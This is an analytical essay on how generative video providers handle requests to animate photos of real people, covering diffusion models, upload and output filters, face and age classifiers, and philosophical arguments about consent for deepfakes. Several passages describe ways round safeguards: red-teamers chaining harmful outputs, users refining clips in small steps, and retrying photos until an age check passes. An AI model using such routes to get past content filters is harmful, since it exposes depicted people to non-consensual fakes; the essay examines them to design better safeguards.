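# How generative video systems should handle requests to animate real people's photos

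## What it means to animate a photo of a real person

Image-to-video generation produces a short video from a single still image and, usually, a written instruction describing what should happen. The image can be a drawing, a landscape or a product shot, but it is often a photograph of a person, and the video shows that person walking, laughing or speaking. Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offer such systems to the public.

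Each request to animate a real person's photo involves a requester, who uploads the photo (the source photo), a provider, which runs the system, and a depicted person, whose likeness is in the photo. Likeness here means a recognisable appearance or voice. The requester and the depicted person are sometimes the same. When they are not, the depicted person may never learn of the request. The provider can carry out the request, ask first for proof that the depicted person agrees, or refuse, and it has to choose with very little information.

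### From one photo to a clip

Animating a photo is easy for the user. In the version that Google added to its Gemini app in July 2025, the user uploads a photo, describes the scene and any dialogue or noises, and gets back eight seconds of video with sound (Li, *Gemini app rolling out Veo 3 photo-to-video generation*). According to gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), the model that Google released in November 2026 makes clips of up to fifteen seconds for $0.07 a second, so a full-length clip costs about a dollar.

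*Image-to-Video Diffusion* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines an image-to-video model as a learned distribution over clips, written p(V | I, τ, c). V is the clip, a sequence of frames. I is the photo, τ is the text, and c stands for any further controls, such as a speech recording, a camera path or a series of body poses. The system draws one clip from the many in this distribution, so the same photo and text can produce a different clip the next time, and none of these clips recovers what the person did after the photo was taken.

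Most current systems generate the clip by diffusion. In training, the developer compresses a real video into a numerical code, Z₀, and mixes it with random noise ε in the proportion √a·Z₀ + √(1−a)·ε. As a falls from 1 to 0, the mixture goes from clean video to pure noise. The network estimates the noise from the mixture, the photo and the text, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To make a new clip, the system starts from noise, removes the estimated noise over many steps and decodes the result into frames.

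Designs differ in how they feed in the photo. In the system described in *One Take, Many Cameras* (2026), the encoded image takes the place of the first frame and has no noise, while every later frame starts as noise. Denoising must then produce frames that fit the first. Training examples are easy to get. As Wang and colleagues explain, developers take an ordinary video, treat its first frame as the photo and use the remaining frames as the right answer. One early collection, WebVid-10M, supplied ten million captioned clips. From enough clips, a model learns what tends to follow a given kind of frame, such as a person bent over a cake blowing or a face turned to the camera blinking, and no step of the process requires the person's name.

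The photo fixes the face, hair, clothes and light, all seen from one side, and the text directs the action. The model has to supply everything else, which for a portrait includes the far side of the head once the person turns, the way the person moves, and the body below the edge of the picture. Given only a head-and-shoulders photo, the model will produce a plausible body that isn't based on the person's real one.

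A photo contains no voice either. Some systems generate one to suit the scene, and others take it from the requester. *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026) describes a model that combines a reference image with a speech recording and a text about the speaker's manner and emotions. The recording drives the movement of the lips and head. The model generates video in five-second stretches (125 frames at 25 frames a second) and carries a compressed memory of past frames into the next stretch so that the face stays the same. The recording need not come from the person in the photo. It could be that person's real voice, a synthetic copy of it, or the requester's own voice.

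The movement can also come from the requester. Google DeepMind advertises that users of its Gemini Omni can supply a video and an image of a character, and the character will match the video's motion and dialogue. If the provider's rules and filters allow it, a requester could film themselves, use a neighbour's photo as the character image, and make the neighbour appear to move and speak as they did.

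*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) treats a recorded video as a partial and lossy observation of an underlying world. Ordinary viewers do roughly the same, assuming that the camera missed a lot but that what it recorded happened. An animated photo looks like such an observation, and its first frame may be one, but the remaining frames don't record a real event, and the clip doesn't show where the record ends.

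### Why a photo differs from a name

A requester can also depict a real person through text alone, for example by asking for a clip of a named president slipping on a banana skin. This works only if the model learned the president's appearance in training, which is likely only for people with many captioned pictures online. A dental nurse from Leeds is fairly well protected from such requests because the model contains nothing about her, and a prompt with her name will produce a video of a stranger in scrubs.

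A source photo takes this protection away, because the request itself now carries her looks. The model needs no earlier trace of her and processes her face exactly as it would a film star's. (The same property is behind much of what people like about these systems. Nobody could animate a great-aunt by typing her name.)

Defences built around fame lose much of their use when users can upload a photo of anyone. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the safeguards on the company's first public video generator, describes lists of blocked words and measures against producing the likeness of well-known public figures. A prominent-person filter, which blocks names or images that match well-known people, would have an entry for a film star but not for a nurse. Screening the text may not help either, because a prompt such as "She starts to dance" contains no name or suspicious word.

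Private individuals are therefore technically as exposed as celebrities, and more exposed where a provider relies on a filter for prominent people. Celebrities may still suffer more misuse, because they attract more requesters and a larger audience, and recordings of their voices are easy to find. A model trained on images of a celebrity may also get their profile right when the uploaded photo doesn't show it. But a nurse can no longer count on obscurity, since one picture from a staff page is enough to make a video. OpenAI treated uploaded images as riskier than text and filtered them more strictly for nudity and suggestive content.

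### Where a provider can step in

A request passes through several stages, and the provider can see different information at each. The 2024 Sora system card is a convenient guide because OpenAI described there, in some detail, the checks it had in place at launch.

Before a user uploads a photo, the provider can set conditions on the account, such as a minimum age, a payment card or a verified identity. OpenAI admitted only users aged 18 or over. These checks give the provider information about the requester, whom it can later suspend, but not about the person in the photo.

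When a user uploads a photo, the provider can examine it on its own. OpenAI compared every uploaded image and video with known child sexual abuse material, using software from the organisation Thorn. It also used a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to estimate whether the photo showed anyone under 18. If the classifier flagged someone as under 18, OpenAI stopped the image-to-video request. The upload is also a natural time to ask who the person is and whether they have agreed, since no clip exists yet and the provider has spent almost nothing.

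The text of a request often can't be judged without the photo. "Make them kiss" is harmless with a picture of newlyweds but not with one of two colleagues. OpenAI therefore had a customised version of its GPT language model review the upload, the text and the output together, to catch combinations that separate checks would miss. The company ran the checks during the seconds it takes to render a video, so users didn't have to wait longer.

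The finished clip also needs a check, because the model adds so much that an acceptable photo and prompt can still produce a video that breaks the rules. Sora's child-safety classifiers examined two frames for every second of output, or about one in twelve for a clip at 25 frames a second, and blocked the whole video if they judged it unsafe. Sound needs a separate check of whose voice it is and what is said. A single spoken sentence can make a video of a politician harmful even when every frame is acceptable.

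After delivering a video, the provider still controls any copy it hosts. OpenAI filtered its public feeds more strictly than private results, took reports from users and removed videos. Once a user downloads the file, only the provenance mark remains, a watermark or signed metadata showing that AI made the file and which system did it. OpenAI let paying users download videos without the visible watermark but kept the metadata in the file. Google DeepMind puts both an invisible watermark, SynthID, and signed metadata into clips from the Gemini app, its Flow studio and YouTube. These marks help a viewer judge whether a clip is real, but they don't show whether the person in it consented.

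Errors occur at every stage, in both directions, and requesters can also build toward a result over several attempts. OpenAI reported that the outside testers it hired to attack Sora before launch would upload the most worrying clip they had obtained as the starting point for the next attempt, reaching results that no single instruction could produce. Normal use now resembles that attack. gen-ai.news describes how users of Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash refine a clip in conversation, with each instruction building on the last. A provider that judges each instruction separately can approve ten small changes without noticing that they add up to a harmful clip.

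All of these checks depend on the model running on the provider's computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, can run it without them.

### The number of requests

Social Media Today (2026) quoted xAI's announcement of 2 February 2026 that Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, had produced 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, an average of 41.5 million a day. Li reported that Google's count for its Veo 3 model in mid-2025 was 40 million videos in seven weeks, fewer than Grok Imagine averaged in a day.

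Social Media Today reported that Grok had about 117 million monthly users across all its features. The figure comes from the stock-market filing of SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *S-1/A* describes Imagine clips of up to 15 seconds with synchronised audio, made from text, reference images or existing visuals. *Making Life Multiplanetary*, an unsigned web summary of SpaceX's offering papers, gives a later, higher count of more than two billion videos a month, but it is much weaker evidence than xAI's own announcement.

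xAI's total takes in clips from text alone and clips with no real person in them, so it is a ceiling on the number of animated photos of people and not an estimate. Still, suppose only one video in a hundred began with such a photo. That would make 415,000 a day from one provider. And the provider has to sort through all 41.5 million to find them. If staff gave each video ten seconds, the job would occupy more than 14,000 people working eight hours a day without a break. Software has to make nearly all of these decisions, and a filter that went wrong once in a thousand videos would go wrong 41,500 times a day.

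### Six test requests

Any rule for these requests should work sensibly in ordinary cases, including those where the provider can learn almost nothing that matters from the photo and the text. The following six cases serve as tests.

1. **The selfie.** An adult uploads a picture of her own face and asks to see herself surfing. In principle this is the easiest case there is. But the upload looks just like one from a former boyfriend who saved the same picture from her profile.

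2. **The grandfather.** A man scans his late grandfather's wedding photo from 1957 and wants him to turn and smile at the bride. Nobody can ask the grandfather. The bride is in the picture too, and she may be alive.

3. **The classmate.** A student copies a classmate's photo from a social media page and asks for a dance. It could be a joke that both will enjoy or the opening move in a campaign of bullying, and the files would be identical. The classmate might be 16 or 20.

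4. **The politician.** A user uploads a press photo of a serving minister and asks for a scene in which she auctions off the parliament building. She would hardly agree to it, and satire that waited for its target's permission would not amount to much. With a sober backdrop and one believable sentence, though, the same photo yields fake news footage.

5. **The birthday child.** A party guest has a picture of a friend's five-year-old behind a cake and would like to see the candles go out. The guest means well and is not the parent. Under OpenAI's 2024 policy for Sora the answer was no, because the company rejected image-to-video requests with real children whatever the text said.

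6. **The licensed actor.** An advertising firm uploads a portrait of a famous actor, whose agency has sold it a licence to use the actor's likeness. The permission sits in a contract that the provider has never seen, and a prominent-person filter will react to the face as it would to any fan's upload. Even with the contract in hand, someone would have to read whether it covers this advertisement or only last year's.

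## Deciding whether a photo shows an identifiable real person

Each of the six test requests came with a description of who is in the picture, but the provider gets only a file. Before applying any consent rule, it has to decide whether the file shows a real person whom others could recognise. A mistake in that decision affects every later step.

### What "identifiable" means

A person in a photo is identifiable if a viewer could work out who it is from the picture, together with what the viewer already knows or can look up with ordinary effort.

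Whether a photo shows an identifiable person depends on who must be able to recognize them. That group has to include the person's acquaintances, because a clip of a private person does most of its damage among people who know them. If only the provider or a random stranger counted, only famous people would be identifiable. Acquaintances often don't need to see a face. A photo taken from behind of a man with a heron tattooed on his neck is enough for everyone at his gym to recognize him. If a woman with a blurred face is standing in the doorway of a village's only bakery, people who live there will presumably recognize her as the baker.

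The test should apply to the finished clip as well as to the photo. For example, a user might upload a photo of a surgeon in a mask with the instruction "she takes off the mask and laughs". The model generates a mouth and chin that aren't really hers, but colleagues who recognise her eyes, her badge and the operating theatre will assume they are. Requested dialogue that includes a person's name can also make her identifiable, even if the photo is too blurred for anyone to recognise her.

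Upload filters tend to combine four separate questions: whether the image contains a face, whether it is a photograph, whether the face belongs to a real person, and which person that is. These questions require different methods, which fail in different ways.

### Faces and photographs

Finding faces in a photo is easier than deciding whether they belong to identifiable real people. A neural network examines the image at many positions and sizes and returns a set of rectangles, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a face. The developer chooses the score above which a rectangle counts as a face. A low threshold produces false detections, such as dolls and electrical sockets, while a high one causes the software to miss faces that are half hidden or turned away.

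A single yes or no is too coarse for a photo of a crowd. A photo of a football stand may contain several hundred faces. The people in the front row are recognisable to their friends, but faces at the back may be six pixels wide, too small for anyone to recognise, and the model will have to make up their features. The filter should therefore consider the size of each face and whether the instruction picks out one person.

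If the provider's rule applies only where the software finds a face, it won't cover the man with the heron tattoo or the baker. Software that detects whole bodies would include them, but it can't tell that the tattoo identifies the man. A general model that reviews the photo and the text together, as OpenAI's did for Sora, has a better chance with name badges, shop signs and shirt numbers, but neither it nor anyone else outside the man's gym can be expected to recognize his tattoo.

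The next check separates photographs from drawings, paintings and computer graphics, so that the system doesn't restrict cartoon characters. But the medium is a poor guide to whether the subject is a real person. A good oil portrait of a serving minister is as much a likeness as a press photo, and a requester can ask for the video to look like news footage. A holiday photo of a film star's wax figure shows no living person, but it is plainly a likeness of the star. A filter that allows every painting, or treats every photographed face as a living person's, will get some of these cases wrong.

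### Whether the person exists

Image generators have made many photorealistic faces that belong to no real person. A filmmaker who invented a character this way may want to animate her, and no real person's consent is needed. To allow this, the provider would have to tell invented faces from real ones.

The obvious tool is a classifier for synthetic images, which looks for statistical traces of the generating process, such as odd textures, unusual relations between neighbouring pixels, or patterns that appear when software splits the image into coarse and fine frequencies. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 ready-made detectors on 126,600 images from 26 recent generators and an equal number of real images. Most scored near 50%, about the same as guessing at random. The detector AIDE, for example, labelled 99.3% of the real images correctly but only 0.1% of the generated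 ones, so it called almost everything real.

Retraining helps a good deal. The best detector in the study, the team's own, reached 88.5% after training on 12,660 images from the same collection. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) attributes the ready-made detectors' poor results to training data that covers only part of what generators can produce, so detectors overfit to the generators in that data. A provider would have to keep retraining as new generators appear.

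Even 88.5% is poor for this purpose. The retrained detector mistook 10.3% of real images for generated ones and recognised 87.3% of the generated ones. Suppose that nine in ten photographic faces that users upload are real. Out of 1,000 uploads, the detector would correctly clear 87 of the 100 invented faces, and it would also clear 93 of the 900 real ones. More than half of the faces it cleared as invented would belong to somebody. (The benchmark also includes animals, objects and landscapes, so the rates for faces alone may differ.)

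Vendors' accuracy figures need similar care. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images, 79 of them fake. A program that always answered "fake" would score 79% on that set. Commercial services had the best typical results, ahead of general vision-language models and free detectors.

Even a perfect detector of synthetic images would show only how a file was made, while the provider wants to know whether the person in it exists. A requester can run a neighbour's photo through an image generator, ask for the same woman in a different coat, and upload the result, which is a synthetic image of a real person. A generator can also invent a face that happens to look just like a woman in Porto. If the invented image matched her passport photo pixel for pixel, only the passport photo would show a real person, and no analysis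 of the pixels could distinguish the two because they would differ only in where they came from.

Provenance marks record some of that history, and they would help with the filmmaker's character if her generator had signed the file. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that such schemes depend on voluntary adoption and don't help with unmarked files. They would also miss the neighbour in the new coat, because her file would be truthfully marked as AI-made.

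A provider can presume that a photographic face is real until the user completes an extra step. APIYI, which resells access to the Seedance video models, describes such a system. The upstream filter assesses the image, not the user's claim that AI made it, so it may flag a realistic invented face as "possibly containing a real person". The user then has to register the face in an asset library, wait about ten seconds for approval, and use the resulting ID in later requests. Registering a real person's face requires that person to complete a liveness check.

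Registration doesn't solve the problem, since the person or system approving the face has to judge from the same pixels. But it attaches the face to an account and a stable ID, which gives the provider something to withdraw if the woman in Porto complains. The presumption delays honest filmmakers and sometimes means they are refused. That seems to me the better way to err, because a delayed short film is easier to put right than a clip of a real person that has already spread.

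### Which person it is

Face-matching software turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers, usually several hundred, so that photos of the same person produce similar lists. If f(x) and f(y) are the lists for photos x and y, a common measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, s = f(x)·f(y) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(y)‖). The software reports a match when s passes a threshold. It can compare the uploaded photo with one other photo or with a gallery, and a prominent-person filter for images uses a gallery.

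False matches become more likely as the gallery grows. If each comparison has probability m of producing a false match and the comparisons are independent, a gallery of N people produces at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − m)^N. If m is one in a million and the gallery contains 10,000 celebrities, about 1% of photos of ordinary people would trigger the filter. At the 415,000 animated photos a day supposed earlier, that is roughly 4,100 daily false alarms.

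These alarms would affect some people more than others. Someone who closely resembles a famous actor will set off the filter with nearly every photo he uploads of himself. He can consent to the use of his own face, so blocking him is a false refusal. But if the prompt gives him the actor's name, viewers will identify the actor, and the lookalike's consent doesn't cover that. Error rates also differ between demographic groups. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that these gaps persist in the one-to-one matching tests run by NIST, the US standards agency.

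### The face-database dilemma

A provider can't identify a private person, such as a nurse, by comparing her photo with a gallery of celebrities. It would need her face and name on file, and because any private person might appear in an upload, it would need nearly everyone's.

Building such a database is itself harmful. Most of the people in it would never have agreed to be there. A thief, a government or a later owner of the company could use it to identify strangers in the street, and unlike a password, a face is hard to change after a leak. Clearview AI built a face search engine from photos it gathered on the web, and Italy's data protection authority fined it 20 million euros in 2022. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation and biometric data, cites this case.

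The database wouldn't even work very well. With 70 million people in the gallery and the same one-in-a-million error rate, each photo would bring up about 70 false candidates on average. A stricter threshold would shorten the list but miss more of the people the database was meant to protect.

A milder option is a voluntary register, where people who object to being animated submit their faces and the provider refuses uploads that match. This respects the choice of those who join, but it protects only people who have heard of it, and the people most concerned about privacy have to submit their faces first. The provider would also have to compute a face template for everyone in every upload, including people who never joined.

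For most requests, the provider does not need to identify the person in the photo. It needs to know whether the photo probably shows a real person and whether anyone has shown that this person agrees to the animation. If the depicted person comes forward, the provider can compare her face directly with the photo, without keeping a gallery of faces. The provider needs to know who someone is only when applying rules that treat prominent people differently.

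### How old the person is

Age matters because many rules treat children differently, and a provider can estimate it without identifying anyone. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes the usual steps. A detector finds the head, a liveness check confirms that a living person is at the camera, a network trained on faces of known age estimates the person's age, and a policy turns that estimate into a decision. The liveness check doesn't help with an uploaded photo, because the person depicted isn't at the camera.

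In December 2024, OpenAI published test results for Sora's under-18 classifier, which was meant to flag realistic children but not adults or fictional children. The percentages below are calculated from OpenAI's counts.

| Images | Number | Flagged as a child | Handled correctly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 97.4% |
| Fictional adults | 965 | 7 | 99.3% |
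| Fictional children | 1,050 | 323 | 69.2% |

OpenAI's table gives 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictional ones. The counts fit the reverse, so the two figures appear to be swapped.

The classifier missed 34 realistic children and flagged nearly a third of the fictional ones, which OpenAI's policy allowed in non-sexual images such as cartoons and sketches. The labels conflated how an image looks ("realistic") with whether its subject exists ("fictitious"), so a lifelike image of an invented child fits both.

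The mix of images also affects how the results carry over to real use. Almost a third of the test set showed realistic children. If 5% of 100,000 uploaded portraits showed children and the rest adults, the same error rates would let through 107 portraits of children and block about 2,500 of adults, which would make up a third of all flagged portraits.

OpenAI gave one figure for all children, which doesn't show how well software handles the hardest cases. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) reports an average error of only 0.75 years for children up to five. Its model overestimates the ages of younger people and underestimates those of older ones, with the crossover somewhere between 30 and 40. Software should have little trouble with the birthday child, but more with the classmate who might be 16 or 20, where errors tend to make a minor look like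 an adult.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed figures, from NIST's tests on about eleven million official photos. In its tables as updated to August 2025, the best of 33 algorithms misclassified 1.9% of 17-year-olds as 25 or older, and the worst misclassified 52%. Averages also hide large differences between groups here. One algorithm from Innovatrics made this mistake with 4.8% of 17-year-olds overall, but with 17% of girls born in East Africa and almost no boys born in Eastern Europe.

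Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and demographic gaps were shrinking among the latest age estimation entries. But Rijo notes that Ofcom, the British regulator, still finds that few tools can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old.

Shops and websites allow for uncertain age estimates by adding a buffer. Under a policy called Challenge-25, anyone the software estimates to be under 25 must show other proof that they are at least 18. Rijo reports that, for one vendor, raising the challenge age from 25 to 31 cut the weighted rate of minors who got through from 2.9% to 0.3%, but raised the share of adults facing a further check from 8.2% to 19.9%. An adult using a website can meet that check with a driving licence. The adult in an uploaded photo usually isn't there to show one, so the provider would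 have to refuse the request or track that person down.

Poor photos reduce accuracy further. NIST's algorithms did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings than on office portraits of the same people, and party snapshots are probably no easier. When a face is small, covered or turned away, the body can help. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a model, MiVOLO, that uses both face and body. The eyes alone are a weak guide. *Periocular Soft Biometrics* (2026) cites a study that sorted people into minors, adults and seniors from the eye region and got 60.2% right.

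The requester can also choose the photo. NIST ran the first six age-estimation algorithms it tested on a man's daily self-portraits, taken the same way for a decade, and even the most consistent algorithm's estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years. Someone with many photos of a 17-year-old can keep uploading them until one passes the age check. If each photo independently had a 5% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass about 40% of the time. To detect that all ten show the same girl, the provider would have to match faces across the account's uploads, which would create a small face database. Counting age refusals per account is less precise, but it doesn't require a record of anyone's face.

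## Consent: who can give it, and for what

Once a provider presumes that a photo shows a real person, it has to decide whether that person's agreement matters. Most of the philosophical work on this concerns deepfakes, realistic fake recordings of real people, and a lifelike clip made from someone's photo is one of these. The argument for a consent rule has four premises:

1. A convincing video made from someone's photo presents that person as doing or saying something they did not do or say.
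2. People have a claim against others presenting them in this way.
3. Only the person concerned can waive that claim.
4. Whoever makes the video on request shares responsibility for it.

If all four claims are true, a provider that animates a photo without the depicted person's agreement helps to wrong that person. All four are plausible, but testing shows that each needs some revision.

### Whether anyone has to believe the video

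An animated photo almost always shows something that didn't happen, but it may not convince anyone that it did. De Ruiter (2021) points out in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that a falsehood deceives only if someone believes it, and that many deepfakes fool no one. For example, a man who edits his wife into a late-night talk show doesn't make her believe she was on it.

A fake can hurt someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, retell a legend, almost certainly false, in which the young Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that his opponent has sex with pigs. He knows nobody will believe it, but he wants to make the man deny it. With a deepfake, the opponent would have to call a press conference about a video that most people already think is fabricated. Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary harm, which means forcing someone to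 make a statement they never wanted to make. A nurse whose colleagues are passing round a fake clip of her faces a similar choice on a smaller scale. She can raise it with her manager, or say nothing and wonder who has seen it.

Animating someone's photo without consent can wrong them even if the video is accurate. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) compares an accurate deepfake to a forged cheque. If A owes B £50, and B steals A's chequebook and writes himself a cheque for exactly £50, the amount is right, but B has still wronged A because only A had the authority to sign. Similarly, if a broadcaster animates a press photo to show a minister signing a treaty that she really did sign, the event is real, but her movements in the video are fabricated. Genuine footage of the signing needs no permission because it records what she did in public, but that reason doesn't apply to the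 animation, which isn't a recording.

The premise is therefore stronger if it is limited to the claim that the video shows a lifelike performance the person never gave. That claim doesn't depend on what viewers believe, so a watermark or caption won't remove the person's complaint.

### What the claim protects

De Ruiter bases the claim partly on Kant's principle that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. Making a video of a woman against her will violates that principle, but so do many other ways of ignoring her wishes. To explain what is special about faces and voices, de Ruiter turns to the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who argued that people are their bodies more than they have them. Others know us through our faces and voices, and we partly know ourselves that way. One woman who found a fake sex video of herself described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!"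 and panicking as she saw her own face move and react. From this de Ruiter derives a right to digital self-representation. It forbids realistic footage of people to which they would object, but doesn't let them control everything others say or show about them.

Kirkpatrick argues more broadly that people have authority over the use of their features to create new performances, whether or not they would mind the result. He compares a deepfake to a harmless trespass, in which someone who walks through your house and disturbs nothing has still wronged you.

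These views disagree about a case like this one. A man animates a photo of his friend so that she appears to surf, and plays the clip as a surprise at her birthday party. De Ruiter would probably allow it, since the man has no reason to expect her to object, deceives nobody and means well. Kirkpatrick would require her permission. Between friends, de Ruiter's answer seems closer to how decent people behave. But a provider doesn't know the friend, so it can't guess what she would mind and can find out only if someone asks her. In practice, then, both views lead the provider to ask at upload whether she has agreed.

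#### Drawing and imagination

Kirkpatrick thinks some uses of a person's likeness without permission don't wrong that person, such as showing a hairdresser a stranger's photo, painting a celebrity from a public picture as a hobby, or drawing a crude caricature of a politician for an animation. A painter interprets the subject through her own skill, while software processes the subject's features and produces a performance from them.

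This gives the right answer in most cases, but it depends too much on which tool was used. If an animator spent a month building by hand a photorealistic scene in which a neighbour confesses to theft, the neighbour would have the same complaint as if software had made it in a minute. Software can also turn a minister's photo into a cartoon that nobody would mistake for a recording. De Ruiter's emphasis on hyper-realistic footage handles both cases better. A provider can reasonably ask for less when the output is plainly a drawing.

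*Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (Benn, 2025) describes two ways in which an image can be "of" someone. It can look like the person, or it can derive from a photograph of the person. Resemblance alone may not be enough. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace Churchill's profile, it hasn't depicted Churchill. The same goes for the invented face that matches the woman in Porto. Origin can matter even without resemblance. A photo of someone from the neck down is still a photo of her, and Benn argues that turning it into pornography requires her consent even if nobody could recognise her. Requiring consent would be excessive for harmless content, such as a video that makes an anonymous pair of hands play the piano, because few people would want a say over it.

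Benn also notes that photographs have never been pure records. Victorian studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* concludes from this history of trickery that viewers should go back to doubting all images, including photographs. That would make people harder to deceive, but it would do little to help the woman who panicked when she saw her own face animated.

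Private deepfakes are harder to distinguish from imagination. Kirkpatrick discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Carl Öhman in which a man makes a pornographic deepfake of a woman, and it is guaranteed that nobody but him will ever see it or know about it. Many people feel that he has wronged her but don't object to a private fantasy with the same content. Öhman explains this by arguing that such videos belong to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick replies that a deepfake of a rich and powerful man would wrong him too. Kirkpatrick thinks the difference is that a video exists outside its maker's head and uses the woman's likeness as material. He concedes that this won't persuade readers who don't share the intuition, and he cites two philosophers, Story and Jenkins, who doubt that a purely private deepfake is inherently wrong.

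A provider can leave this dispute unresolved because the puzzle depends on guaranteed secrecy, which doesn't exist here. The provider's computers produce the clip, and the requester can usually download and forward it.

### Satire, and the limits of a waiver

If only the depicted person can waive the claim, a serving minister can decide which jokes people make about her. Kirkpatrick's example of acceptable satire is a drawn caricature. He also holds that disclaimers don't remove the wrong, so on his account a photorealistic parody would wrong the minister even with a disclaimer.

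A more sensible view is that the minister has a claim, but the public's interest in mocking the powerful can outweigh it. The clip of her auctioning off the parliament building would then be acceptable, because it comments on how she does her job and nobody should mistake it for news. A sexual clip of her would not be acceptable, nor would a serious one of her announcing that the banks will close tomorrow.

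Some viewers, though, will believe even an obvious fake. Rini and Cohen describe a video that a Flemish socialist party released in 2018, in which Donald Trump appeared to urge Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The mouth didn't match the face, and the last line stated that the video was fake. Some commenters on the party's Facebook page still thought it was real. An exception for satire should therefore require a label that stays visible throughout the clip. The minister's claim still stands, but the label reduces the harm that must be weighed against the satire.

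Even genuine consent can also be insufficient. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose team secretly orders a fake recording of him verbally abusing a minority, so that he can gain votes from it and truthfully deny having said it. The politician has consented, but he can waive only his own complaint, and the people abused in the recording also have one.

### The provider's share of responsibility

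De Ruiter leaves open how much responsibility falls on those who build and supply the technology. A camera manufacturer seems to carry little, because it sells a device and never sees the pictures, while a studio that forges a picture to order carries a good deal. An image-to-video provider resembles the studio, since it receives the photo and the instruction and renders every frame itself.

Unlike a studio, a provider has no employee looking at each job, and with tens of millions of videos a day, nobody can expect it to notice everything a person would. It can still ask at upload whether the requester has permission. If the requester lies, most of the blame shifts to them. A provider that never asked can't use this defence. The requester could often have used an open-weight model instead, but that is a weak defence because the provider still made the clip.

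By this argument, the provider has a duty to ask about consent and to check the answers in proportion to the risk, but it isn't guilty of every lie it doesn't catch.

### The case for banning only harmful content

The main alternative to requiring consent is to make any video that isn't sexual, fraudulent, threatening or otherwise harmful. One advantage is that the provider can inspect both the instruction and the finished clip, whereas it usually has no evidence of permission. Another is that birthday surprises, family keepsakes and most jokes could go ahead without proof of consent. A strict consent rule would block or delay many clips that nobody would have minded.

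Many people accept online sex work because the performers consent, and condemn deepfake pornography because its subjects don't. Räsänen (2026) challenges this reliance on consent in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, arguing that anyone who accepts online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. If consent makes all the difference, faking a video of someone dancing should be as wrong as faking one of them having sex when they agreed to neither.

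How serious it is to act without consent depends on the act. Someone who approves of both handshakes and sex between willing adults can still think that forcing sex on a person is far worse than forcing a handshake. A provider can therefore consider both consent and the type of content, and ask for stronger evidence of consent as the content becomes more intimate or more damaging.

A harm-only rule is weak because harm often depends on facts that aren't in the file, as with the classmate's dance. Onlookers aren't a reliable guide either. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. Other users offered support and moral reflection, but some also played down the harm or were fascinated by the technology. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how opinion divides among the wider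 public, but it does give a reason not to let bystanders decide for the depicted person what is harmless.

Two rules work best together. Video systems should refuse to make some content regardless of who has consented. For other content, they should require an identifiable private person's agreement before making a lifelike clip of them, because that person knows things about their own life that no filter can detect.

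### What a permission has to settle

"She said yes" is an incomplete report until somebody adds what she said yes to. A permission has at least six dimensions.

| Dimension | What it settles | How a request can exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Whose likeness, and who may use it | The groom has agreed, but the bride beside him hasn't |
| Purpose | What the clip is for | A clip for a leaving party becomes an advertisement |
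| Content | What the person appears to do, say and wear | Surfing turns into a drunken fight on the beach |
| Audience | Who may see it | A clip for the family turns up on a public page |
| Duration | How long the permission lasts | An agency reuses an actor's licence from last year's campaign |
| Withdrawal | How the person can end it, and what happens to existing clips | The provider blocks new clips but keeps showing the old ones |

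An attestation, where the requester ticks a box to say that the depicted person has consented, usually leaves all but the first of these blank. Website terms are no better. Benn observes that people who click "accept" rarely understand what they are granting and often have no practical way to refuse, so this hardly counts as consent.

Permission for one thing doesn't carry over to another. Benn says that agreeing to have sex is not agreeing to be recorded. Kirkpatrick similarly says that someone who sends an intimate picture to a partner hasn't agreed to its being shared online. In the same way, a person who posts a holiday photo has agreed to let others look at it but has not agreed to let them animate it, so a user can't establish consent by pointing out that the photo was on a public profile.

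Withdrawal is the hardest promise to keep, because it can't reach files that others have already downloaded. People should know this before they agree.

### A likeness open to strangers

OpenAI's Sora 2 app let users create a reusable likeness of themselves, called a cameo, and choose who could put it in videos. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let everyone use hers. According to her account, which Willison (2025) quotes, she then found a stranger's video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile contained many videos of women with pregnant bellies, and she immediately recognised it as fetish content.

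Her permission covered the right person and placed no limit on who could use it. But she did not specify a purpose, and the video was objectionable because of its purpose. The same clip could have been a friend's joke about a large lunch. Benn borrows a definition that fits this case well, under which material is pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will use it as pornography. A nude photo of Marilyn Monroe could count as pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*, and even a picture without nudity, such as one of shoes, can count if someone makes it for shoe fetishists.

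Willison doubts that any classifier could protect people against this, given how many fetishes there are. He is surely right about a classifier that checks one clip at a time. But Notopoulos worked it out from the profile, which the provider could also have checked. Software can detect the pattern when an account makes forty pregnancy videos of different women, but not when a new account has made only one.

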